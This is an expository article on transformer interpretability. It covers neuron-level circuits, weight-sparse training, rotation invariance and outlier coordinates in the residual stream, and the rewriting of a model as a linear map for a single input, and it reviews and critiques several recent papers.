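Circuits made from neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made from coordinates of the MLP outputs, even though there are fewer output coordinates than neurons. Arora and colleagues think this is because neurons are a privileged basis and the output coordinates are not. Earlier studies that found neurons to be a poor basis had often tested the outputs instead. With a better method for estimating contributions, called RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That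 made the neuron circuits about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, which are learned directions meant to be easier to interpret. The comparison with output coordinates gave similar results in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

Arora and colleagues then asked a chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions looked meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their names, but scaling the "state" group did not. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state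 capital, but for a different state.

Scaling a single neuron in layer 23, which the automatic description linked to state capitals, could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. The multiplier only ranged from 0 to 2, a relatively mild intervention. This is good evidence that the neuron helps to turn a state into its capital on questions of this form. The evidence for the groups of neurons is weaker, because the researchers chose both the members and the multiplier by hand, and a multiplier of −4 can push a neuron far outside its normal range.

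### What a small circuit says about meaning

The agreement results show that, on these prompts, information about whether the subject is singular or plural passes through a small number of neurons. They show less about how the model produces a verb. Mean ablation preserves what the other neurons contribute on every prompt, such as making a verb likely to come next. The attention heads aren't part of these circuits and run as usual. So the 200 neurons are the ones whose variation matters for choosing between two verb forms when the rest is left in place.

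A small circuit can also contain polysemantic neurons. In the made-up example above, if every prompt were either a recipe or ordinary French, neuron 1 would look like a pure recipe neuron. A circuit containing it could be perfectly faithful on those prompts, and you couldn't tell from the score what the neuron does in contracts. Templated prompts vary one thing and hold most others fixed, so they are good for finding the neurons that carry a distinction but provide little evidence of what else those neurons do.

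The descriptions of neurons in these circuits suggest that this is a practical problem. In one agreement task, a neuron in layer 19 contributed most at the subject noun. Arora and colleagues read its top examples and found that its negative activations occur on plural subjects in English. The automatic description for those activations was "direct references to objects or concepts", which would not help anyone predict the effect of changing the neuron. Its positive activations seemed to respond, less cleanly, to Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of the verb "to be able to".

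In a separate experiment on addition, a neuron in layer 28 contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in 7. Its description referred to years in texts about US presidents. This may be related to its role in addition, because the description's examples, 2017 and 1797, also end in 7. Perhaps the neuron has one fairly general function and a poor description. But a researcher who had only the description would not have predicted the neuron's role in addition.

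### Training a model to have usable neurons

If ordinary training produces neurons that are hard to label, one option is to change the training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI to do this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept across many neurons.

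The models are small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training goes on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task with everything else mean-ablated (fixed at its average activation). The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

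One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node can be a neuron or a single channel in an attention head or the residual stream. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. At least on this task, each neuron's term in the sum has an obvious meaning.

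A circuit for closing lists provided a better test because it led to predictions about new inputs. The model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. Gao and colleagues found that an attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal, and the model should close a nested list with too few brackets. This happened in the complete model, and even in ordinary dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment also made the sparse model add a bracket, as predicted.

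Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Making a model sparser without making it larger worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. Even in their small models, some concepts remained spread over several nodes that also did other things.

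Korznikov and colleagues restricted activations instead of weights, and their results also suggest that sparsity makes neurons easier to name. They had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. Accuracy was 87% for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. A dense model with equally wide layers reached 67%, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than from extra neurons.

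### Small circuits the model does not use

A small, readable circuit can still misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer versions of OpenAI's sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits. Drori then ran the same circuit search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" if it began with a man's name and "when" if it began with a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the similar real task of choosing "he" or "she".

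The search had found nodes whose deletion produced the desired answer, whether or not the model normally computes it. Deleting nodes also changed the roles of some that remained. One responded to men's names in the original model, but to women's names, with the opposite sign, once the rest of the network was gone. In another test, Drori searched for circuits using sentences about one man and one woman, where the pronoun had to match the first person named. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun that didn't match the second person, so they failed when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those cases right.

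Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. He also used zero ablation instead of OpenAI's mean ablation, which he suspects would have given larger but more faithful circuits. A commenter on his post suspected that recent neuron circuits have the same flaw, but had not checked. Arora and colleagues' circuits may be less prone to it, because the researchers ranked neurons by estimated contribution instead of searching for the set with the best score. However, they tested those circuits on new sentences from the same templates, and Drori's circuits failed on a different kind of test.

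Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights without choosing a task. They removed a weight, found where in a body of text this changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

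By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable description, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. Those two models were trained on different kinds of text. Drori's models allow a fairer comparison, with 9.6% in a sparse model and 1.5% in a dense one of the same design. The descriptions cover when a weight matters, but not what it does. Sparsity raises the share considerably, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short, reliable description.

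### Whether neurons are the right unit

The argument for working with neurons is that they are already in the model, so a researcher can read and change a neuron's activation without first training another network to approximate the layer. Arora and colleagues point out that learned alternatives leave errors and can have polysemantic features too, and they recommend getting as much as possible from neurons first. Their steering results support this, since a neuron can be useful for controlling a model before anyone can fully explain it.

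The opposing argument is that a neuron is a real part of the network only in the way that a letter is a real part of a sentence. If the network stores a concept across 20 neurons, each of which also helps to store many others, then we should name the concept and not look for it in individual neurons. Korznikov and colleagues' compressed layer works this way, and the poor descriptions of Llama's neurons are at least consistent with the argument. The small agreement circuits do not refute it, because a concept spread over 200 neurons is still not stored in any single one.

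Both sides could accept nearly all of the experimental results. They disagree about what to do with a list of neurons that is causally accurate but too long to read. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to group them. The explanation in the Dallas experiment already used groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Any grouping of the neurons gives the same exact sum, so the sum cannot show which groups are right.

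## Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream

A logit also splits exactly into one share per coordinate of the residual stream. Unlike with neurons, no nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so we can rotate the coordinates without changing any output. The rotation does change their shares, so the shares reflect the choice of coordinates as much as the model. Training could still make some coordinates special, and there is good evidence that it usually does, but this doesn't show that those coordinates mean anything.

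### The same model in other coordinates

To rotate the stream's vector h, we multiply it by an orthogonal matrix R, which preserves lengths and angles. The transpose Rᵀ undoes the rotation. To keep the model's function the same, we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left, including the embedding, and every matrix that reads from the stream by Rᵀ on the right. The stream now holds Rh instead of h. A layer that used to compute Wh now computes

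(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

and so receives exactly what it received before. Adding contributions together causes no trouble either, because R(a + b) = Ra + Rb.

A rotation doesn't change RMSNorm's σ, because σ depends only on the vector's length. The learned gains are a problem, because each one multiplies a particular coordinate. But the model always multiplies the result by a matrix next, so we can multiply each column of that matrix by the corresponding gain and set the gains to 1. The model still computes the same function, and the normalisation now treats all directions alike.

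GPT-2's version, LayerNorm, needs one more step because it also subtracts the average coordinate. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so we can instead subtract each contribution's own average when a layer writes it to the stream. The stream's coordinates then always average zero, so the subtraction inside LayerNorm does nothing and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm. LayerNorm's added constants can move into the constants of the next layer. If the gains stay in the normalisation, far fewer rotations work. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured how much of a rotation the normalisation and surrounding weights of a GPT-2-sized model would fail to absorb. Under RMSNorm, the relative error was 0.002 for a rotation that only swaps coordinates and flips signs, and 0.33 for one that mixes all the coordinates.

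The symmetry also holds in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated a trained 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation had a single gain. On average, the loss rose by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. Engineers already use this property, known as computational invariance. As He, Noci and colleagues (2024) mention in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, the QuaRot method rotates trained models so that they lose less accuracy when stored at low precision.

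### One logit, two lists of shares

Suppose the final stream is h = (3, 1), the readout direction for some token is u = (1, 1), and σ is 1. The logit is 3×1 + 1×1 = 4. We now rotate both vectors by 45 degrees.

| Coordinates | Stream | Readout direction | First share | Second share | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rotated by 45° | (1.41, 2.83) | (0, 1.41) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

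The first coordinate supplies three quarters of the logit before the rotation and none after it. By choosing other angles, we can make its contribution any value from −0.24 to 4.24, while the logit stays at 4.

A head's share of the logit, unlike a coordinate's, doesn't change under rotation. If one head wrote (2, 0) and another wrote (1, 1), each contributes 2 to the logit. After the rotation their outputs are (1.41, 1.41) and (0, 1.41), and each still contributes 2, because rotating a head's output and the logit direction together doesn't change their dot product.

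Ablation doesn't show which list of coordinate shares is right. Setting the first coordinate to zero lowers the logit from 4 to 1 in the original coordinates and leaves it at 4 in the rotated ones, matching the share in each list. The results differ because the ablations remove different directions from the same model. The first removes (1, 0) and the second removes (0.71, −0.71), both written in the original coordinates. With attention heads, the predictions failed because later layers responded to the ablation. Here the predictions can be perfect and still give no reason to split the vector along those directions rather than others.

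### Which splits survive

Other parts of a transformer have symmetries too. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists them for a small model with ReLU neurons and RMSNorm, and the table extends that list slightly.

| Part | Change that leaves the function alone | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Any rotation, once the gains are folded in | Each head's and each neuron's share of a logit | Each coordinate's share |
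| A head's queries and keys | Any invertible matrix on the queries, with its inverse transpose on the keys | Which tokens the head attends to | Individual query and key coordinates |
| A head's values | Any invertible matrix on the values, with its inverse in the output matrix | What the head writes to the stream | Individual value coordinates |
| MLP neurons | Reordering, or (with ReLU) scaling a neuron's input weights up and its output weights down by the same positive factor | Each neuron's share of a logit | A neuron's position in the list and the size of its activation |

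Inside heads, McCann includes only rotations, but any invertible matrix works if no normalisation comes between it and its inverse. Llama models encode position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates, so fewer matrices work for their queries and keys.

A split that fails this test depends on an arbitrary choice of how to write the model down. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because head shares stay the same under every change in the table and can still predict the effects of ablations poorly.

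### Coordinates that stand out

The 2021 paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* argued from this symmetry that the stream has no privileged basis. If the directions of a model's features are unrelated to the coordinates, each feature should spread over all the coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature's component along a typical coordinate would be about 3% of the feature's length (1/√1280).

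In real transformers, however, some coordinates stand out. Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large models reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their 200-million-parameter model, counting any value above 6 in absolute size as an outlier. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced at least one outlier over a test batch.

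They also wanted a measure without an arbitrary cutoff, and chose kurtosis. It divides the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean by the square of their average squared deviation, so a few very large values raise it a lot. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a vector that points in a random direction follow a bell curve, so a stream with no special coordinates should score about 3. The trained model scored far higher. When the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations, the score fell to almost exactly 3. (A score of 3 is weaker evidence than a high one, because features whose own strengths follow a bell curve could also produce it.)

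LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of the outliers because it treats coordinates individually. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version of LayerNorm that applies one gain to the whole vector and doesn't subtract the mean. The outliers remained and were, if anything, slightly more extreme.

Numerical precision was another possible cause of the outliers. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model had barely affected its loss. The researchers then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, and both learned as well as an ordinary model. In one, every layer used the same rotation, so the layers and the stream used different coordinate systems. Kurtosis was about 3 in the stream's coordinates and high in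 the layers' coordinates. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation, and the layers' coordinates showed only slight outliers.

The outliers therefore depend on many layers sharing the coordinates in which their weights are stored. The Adam optimiser adjusts the weights in those same coordinates during training. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, but had not tested a different optimiser.

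### How far Adam explains the outliers

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's update by the square root of that average. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. Leaving out the minus sign, ordinary gradient descent steps in the direction (3, 1). Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own size and goes in the direction (1, 1).

If we rotate the weights by 45 degrees, as before, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again steps along (1, 1), and rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), so Adam now changes only the first weight. Gradient descent would take the same step in either coordinate system. This is why only Adam can favour particular coordinates, at least when nothing else in the training setup does.

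Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested this by training 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 with different optimisers. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam, and rotates the result back. Most of their models used a single gain for normalisation and, in the attention heads, a modified softmax that lets a head's attention add up to less than 1. An ordinary softmax makes the total exactly 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to puts most of its attention on the first token. In the table below, lower perplexity means better predictions.

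| Optimiser | Change from the standard setup | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | None | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (scales each weight's step, like Adam) | None | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 8 times as many steps | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 8 times as many steps | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | None | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary softmax | 323 | 27.3 |
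| OrthoAdam | One gain per coordinate | 381 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188 | 26.6 |

In the table, the model trained by gradient descent with momentum predicted text better than the Adam model and had almost no outliers, so outliers are not necessary for learning the task. The comparison between Adam and OrthoAdam is even better controlled, because the two differ only in the coordinates in which they scale updates.

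The last three rows show that Adam isn't the only cause of the outliers. They returned even under OrthoAdam when the model used an ordinary softmax or normalisation that treats coordinates individually. The normalisation gains are easy to fold into neighbouring weights after training, but during training they give the model another way to treat coordinates differently. The effect of the softmax also varies between architectures. In a longer-trained GPT-2 model with an ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 142 to 20 at all tokens after the first. In a Llama 2 model of similar size, kurtosis was 170 with or without OrthoAdam. Adding the modified softmax reduced it to 6.9.

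He et al. similarly attribute extreme outliers to a combination of normalisation layers and optimisers that scale each weight separately. They measured outliers with a variant of kurtosis whose minimum is 1. A standard 125-million-parameter model trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam, scored 61. Switching to SOAP, which applies AdamW in rotated coordinates chosen from the gradients, reduced the score to 5.1. Keeping AdamW but redesigning the layers to work without standard normalisation reduced it to 12.

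Future models may have fewer outliers for this reason. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARO* that several newer optimisers, including SOAP and Muon, in effect take steps in rotated coordinates, and that developers have begun to use such methods for frontier models. An interpretation that relies on outlier coordinates might then apply only to models trained in a particular way.

### Special coordinates need not be meaningful

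A privileged coordinate need not correspond to anything a person could name. In the models that Kaul and colleagues examined, the same coordinates were outliers whatever the text, and they suspect that these coordinates are by-products of the optimiser and don't represent any feature of the input. If a coordinate is large on every input, a large value can't indicate the topic, although smaller variations in the value might still carry information.

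The outliers still matter a great deal for storage, so a coordinate can be important for compressing a model without corresponding to a concept. When Kaul and colleagues stored the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter model with 4 bits each, its perplexity rose from 13.4 to about 3,578. The perplexity of a model trained with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax rose only from 13.3 to 13.6.

To show that coordinates are meaningful as well as special, researchers need to compare them with random directions. Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* recounts that work on visualising features in image models found natural axes to be interpretable more often than random directions, though the researchers who did that work described the question as contested. The coordinates that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied in BERT, a language model, did no better than random directions.

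In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether a network can recover from a random rotation. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated the values in a layer just before its nonlinear function, froze that layer, and retrained all the later ones. They then did the same to the next layer, and so on. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and accuracy suffered about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. We would expect this where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate, whereas in the residual stream a rotation can be undone.

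Even there, different networks did not learn the same axes. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random seeds and matched their neurons as closely as possible. The matched neurons were no more correlated in wide networks than in narrow ones. At most widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. A basis can therefore be very important in one network without being required by the task.

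### Reading concepts from the standard coordinates

Nalagatla argues that researchers can read features from a transformer's standard coordinates without learning a rotation. The method feeds each vocabulary token to the model on its own and records only the sign of each coordinate. For a category such as animals, it takes 50 example tokens and finds the coordinates whose signs best separate those tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. A new token's score is the fraction of those coordinates that have the expected sign.

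Across four language models and 175 categories, the average AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a category scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. In the main comparison, a trained linear classifier improved on the sign method by only 0.018.

Nalagatla also flipped the signs of a category's coordinates in a late layer, which lowered the logits of that category's tokens by between 5 and 24, depending on the model. Flipping the same number of random coordinates, or those of another category excluding any shared ones, had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses information carried by those sign patterns. The effect appeared only when Nalagatla flipped more than about 200 to 500 coordinates at once.

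That last detail makes the result less relevant to privileged axes than it first seems. Suppose a category shifts the stream in a direction unrelated to the coordinates. The shift will still have a small component along nearly every coordinate, and a vote among hundreds of slightly informative signs can detect it very accurately. After a random rotation, a different set of coordinates might work just as well. Testing this would require repeating the whole procedure in randomly rotated coordinates, whereas the main experiments compare the results with random groups of tokens, shuffled weights and untrained models. Nalagatla concludes only that the standard coordinates are sufficient for reading features, and that they need not be the only or the best ones.

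### Models trained from different seeds

If the task or the architecture determined what each coordinate means, models trained from different random seeds should have coordinates with the same meanings, though possibly in a different order. McCann tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70m with different seeds. For pairs of models, he ran the same text through both and found the rotation that best mapped one model's activations onto the other's.

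These rotations looked random. By a standard measure of distance between matrices, they were on average 31.99 from no rotation, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would be about 32 away. The nearest reordering of the coordinates was 29.6 away, about what one would expect for the best reordering of a random rotation. The models therefore don't share a set of axes. But the measure averages over all 512 coordinates, so a few matching outlier coordinates would barely change it.

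McCann also makes a stronger claim, that the models compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a rotation. The main evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a small number of learned directions. When McCann applied one model's autoencoder to another model, the autoencoder did worse in the later layers than predicting the average activation. After the best rotation, it recovered 85% to 99% of the variance.

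This result doesn't show that the individual features match. In a much smaller model trained on sequences of brackets, McCann's autoencoder also recovered 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise that had the same averages and correlations as the real activations. A rotation that lines up the main directions of variation could therefore produce a high score without matching the features. A more specific test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.44 across layers after rotation, compared with less than 0.08 before.

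The components matched less well than the activations. McCann aligned pairs of bracket models as closely as he could, allowing for all the symmetries in his list, but the effects of ablating heads and layers in one model correlated with those in the other at only 0.52 to 0.69. So even when two models behave alike and their activations differ roughly by a rotation, an account of which parts matter in one may not apply to the other.

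Oskin found similarly unrelated coordinates in two GPT-2-sized models trained from different seeds. After he aligned the directions used to produce logits, the models' concept directions in earlier layers were on average 89.7 degrees apart, about what chance would give. Repeated measurements within a single model differed by about 20 degrees.

Oskin then tried to choose the coordinates himself. He drew a random basis before training and added a penalty that pushed activations in the first half of the network to be uncorrelated along its axes. These models also had a fixed rotation halfway through and a penalty that kept early activations away from the output directions. Seven of eight runs trained successfully. Squared correlations between the chosen axes were 3 to 28 times smaller than in comparison bases. Scores on language tests stayed within the normal range, and perplexity rose only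 from 19.1 to 19.5.

A developer could therefore give several models a common set of axes, which might make the models easier to compare. But the axes may be uncorrelated without being interpretable, because Oskin's penalty constrains only the correlations between coordinates, not what each coordinate represents.

### Privileged subspaces

A set of directions can be special even if none of the standard coordinates is. For example, we can define a subspace by the effect its contents have on the output. If we rotate the stream and the matrices that read it, the subspace rotates too and keeps the same effect, so it isn't arbitrary in the way that coordinate shares are.

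Guda proposes a decomposition of this type in an essay on the forum LessWrong. At each layer, it separates the part of the stream that lies along the output direction of the token the model will predict. It divides the rest into three groups of directions, ordered by how much the stream varies along them from prompt to prompt. The four parts add up exactly to the stream, and rotating the model rotates all of them together, but they depend on the choice of prompts. The group with the most variation had about 4 effective dimensions on a set of tightly controlled questions and about 14 on a more varied set of prompts.

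Guda tested the groups by applying a fixed random rotation within one group, leaving the rest of the stream unchanged. He did this about 70% of the way through the network, at every step of generating a reply. Rotating the group with the most variation changed 64% of replies at the first token and turned 42% into a different kind of response. Rotating a random 12-dimensional subspace typically left the first 20 or so tokens unchanged and altered the kind of response in only 1.5% of cases. Some of this difference may reflect the size of the disturbance, because rotating the group with the most variation probably moves the stream further than rotating 12 random directions.

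Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, also concerns a privileged subspace rather than privileged axes. It describes a small set of representations that Claude can report on and use in reasoning, alongside much more processing of other kinds. According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), the Anthropic researchers located this region by using the Jacobian, which records how small changes in the stream affect later values, to find directions with a strong causal influence on the output. The region is narrow and confined to the intermediate layers. Guda's groups are defined relative to an output direction in the final layer, so they may or may not overlap with this region.

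Finding such a subspace narrows down where to look, but it doesn't determine how to divide the subspace into parts, because we can still rotate the directions inside it. The subspace's total contribution to a logit then stays the same while the shares of the individual directions change, as they did for (3, 1). The sum is exact for every such set of directions, so naming separate concepts within the subspace requires some further reason to prefer one set.

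## Rewriting the model as a linear map for one input

The splits by head, neuron and coordinate divide up what a model has already written to the residual stream. They don't trace a logit back to the words of the prompt, because the normalisation, attention and activation functions in between are nonlinear. For any single prompt, we can hold the nonlinear parts of these steps at the values they took and write the whole model as a sum of matrices multiplied by the input embeddings. The sum is exact apart from rounding, but the same matrices may not be right for any other prompt.

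### Freezing the nonlinear steps

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed how to rewrite current open models as a linear map for one input. The method relies on each nonlinear step taking a vector that depends linearly on its input and multiplying it by a quantity that depends nonlinearly on that input. RMSNorm multiplies the vector by 1/σ. The Swish activation function, x × sigmoid(x), multiplies each number by a gate between 0 and 1. An attention head multiplies vectors from different positions by its attention weights and adds them up.

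Golden runs the model on a prompt, records σ, the gates and the attention weights, and then treats them all as constants. Only matrix multiplications and additions remain, so the model collapses into one matrix per input token:

y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ

Here each x is a token's embedding and y is the final vector, from which the model computes its logits. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian. A Jacobian is a table of the derivatives of each output number with respect to each input number. "Detaching" a quantity means telling the software that computes the derivatives to treat it as a constant. The formula has no term for constants added inside the layers, but many open models have no such constants.

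Golden tested this on six families of models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The largest model was a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the relative error was about 10⁻³ with 16-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit arithmetic. A revised version of Golden's paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports errors below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit arithmetic, for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise, as we would expect if the formula is an identity and rounding is the only source of error.

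The result is a long description. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, so a prompt of eight tokens produces about 75 million numbers, and these numbers change from prompt to prompt.

### The right value with the wrong slope

Suppose a model takes a single number x and computes x², written as x × x. If the input is 3 and we freeze one of the factors at 3, we get the linear map 3x, which gives exactly 9, as the model does. At x = 4, the same map gives 12, but the model gives 16. The map's slope is 3, while the model's slope at x = 3 is 6.

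The ordinary derivative has the opposite problem. It gives the right slope, but multiplying it by the input gives 6 × 3 = 18, twice the true output. We can correct the value by subtracting 9, which gives the tangent line 6x − 9, but that constant part of the output can't be attributed to the input.

| Input | x² | Frozen map, 3x | Tangent line, 6x − 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
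| 4 | 16 | 12 | 15 |

Language models behave similarly. When Golden multiplied the ordinary Jacobian by the embeddings, the result was not close to the model's output. The detached Jacobian reproduced the output, but Golden states that it is accurate only at the input where it was computed. The matrices computed at nearby inputs are extremely different. The first version of the paper called the model locally linear, and the revised version calls it "pointwise" linear.

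Golden argues that this matters less for language models than it might seem, because prompts consist of whole tokens and nobody needs the output for an embedding slightly different from a real one. But replacing one word with another changes the embedding much more than slightly. Golden's method handles the new prompt by running the model on it and computing new matrices, so the old matrices aren't used to predict the new output.

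### What low rank can show

Golden also claims that the matrices have a very simple structure. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple terms, each of which measures how far the input points along one direction and writes a multiple of another direction. The strengths of these terms, s₁, s₂ and so on, are the matrix's singular values. Golden summarises them with the stable rank, where s₁ is the largest:

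stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁²

A stable rank of 1 means that a single term of the matrix's singular value decomposition makes up the whole matrix. Across 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

The directions were often interpretable too. Llama 3.2 3B continues the Marin prompt with "most", and the strongest output directions corresponded to words like "most" and "first". The input directions corresponded to "bridge", "Marin", "is", and some words with no clear relation to the prompt. Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces.

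However, it is easy to construct a matrix with all of these properties. For any input x and output y, let

M = y xᵀ / (xᵀx)

For a nonzero input x with output y, let M = yxᵀ/(xᵀx). Then Mx = y, because xᵀx is a number, the squared length of x. For example, if x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), then M has the rows (0.6, 1.2) and (0.2, 0.4), and Mx = (3, 1). A matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5 also gives (3, 1), but the two matrices give different outputs for most other inputs. At (2, 1), M gives (2.4, 0.8) and the other matrix gives (6, 0.5).

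With several tokens, we have even more freedom in choosing the matrices. We could build M from the first token's embedding and set every other matrix to zero, or do the same with the last token. Both choices reproduce y exactly, but they attribute the whole output to different tokens.

M has a stable rank of exactly 1. Its input direction is that of x, which corresponds to a word in the prompt, and its output direction is that of y, which corresponds to the model's prediction. We can build M without looking at the model's weights, so low rank and readable directions at a single input are not enough to show how the model got from the prompt to its answer.

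Golden's matrices do come from the weights, so their low rank is a fact about the frozen model. If σ, the gates and the attention weights stayed fixed, most changes to the embedding would have little effect on the output, but in the real model those quantities would change too. The weaker directions are more promising, since M has only one pair. In Qwen 3 14B they corresponded to words about coasts, parts of bridges and places with well-known bridges. These could be traces of intermediate steps, but testing that would require removing them from the real model and checking whether its predictions change as expected.

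Golden tried one kind of intervention. He computed the matrices at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's output. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden gives one such example for each of three models and treats them as validation that the matrices capture real semantic content. But a rank-one matrix built from the same phrase would add a multiple of that phrase's own activation, and adding such activations is a well-known way to steer a model. The experiment would need to show that the detached Jacobian steers the model better than such a rank-one matrix does.

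### One map for each region

Freezing is more informative in simpler networks whose only nonlinear function is ReLU. A ReLU neuron's gate is either 0 or 1, and it changes only when the neuron's input crosses zero. The frozen map is therefore exact throughout a region of inputs, where its slope is also the network's true slope. *Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) describes a large class of networks in these terms. For a given input, the network selects a template for each class and compares the input with it.

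Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a method for explaining classifiers. They recorded which neurons were on for each training example and computed one linear classifier for each on-off pattern. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, and the linear classifier's weights show which input features count for or against each class in that region. The linear classifiers' predictions matched the network's exactly, unlike those of LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around each example.

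N neurons allow up to 2ᴺ patterns, but many never occur. In a network with 22 hidden neurons, trained to classify points in a plane, Chu and colleagues found only 266 of the 4,194,304 possible patterns. Their image classifiers had just ten hidden neurons but still produced many different explanations. About half of the sampled images had a different explanation from the image most similar to them.

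The weights could also be hard to read. Chu and colleagues described them as "cluttered" in a network that distinguished coats from pullovers. After they retrained the network to have sparse, non-negative weights, the explanations clearly highlighted collars and shoulders. Accuracy on new images fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%. The explanations were exact for both networks, so the added constraints were what made them easier to read.

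A decision tree can also represent the regions, as *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows. Each branch tests whether one neuron is on, and each leaf holds a linear map. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute x² for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. The tree had 16 leaves, but many required contradictory conditions, and removing those leaves left five. The map in the leaf for inputs above 1 is 3.47x − 2.83.

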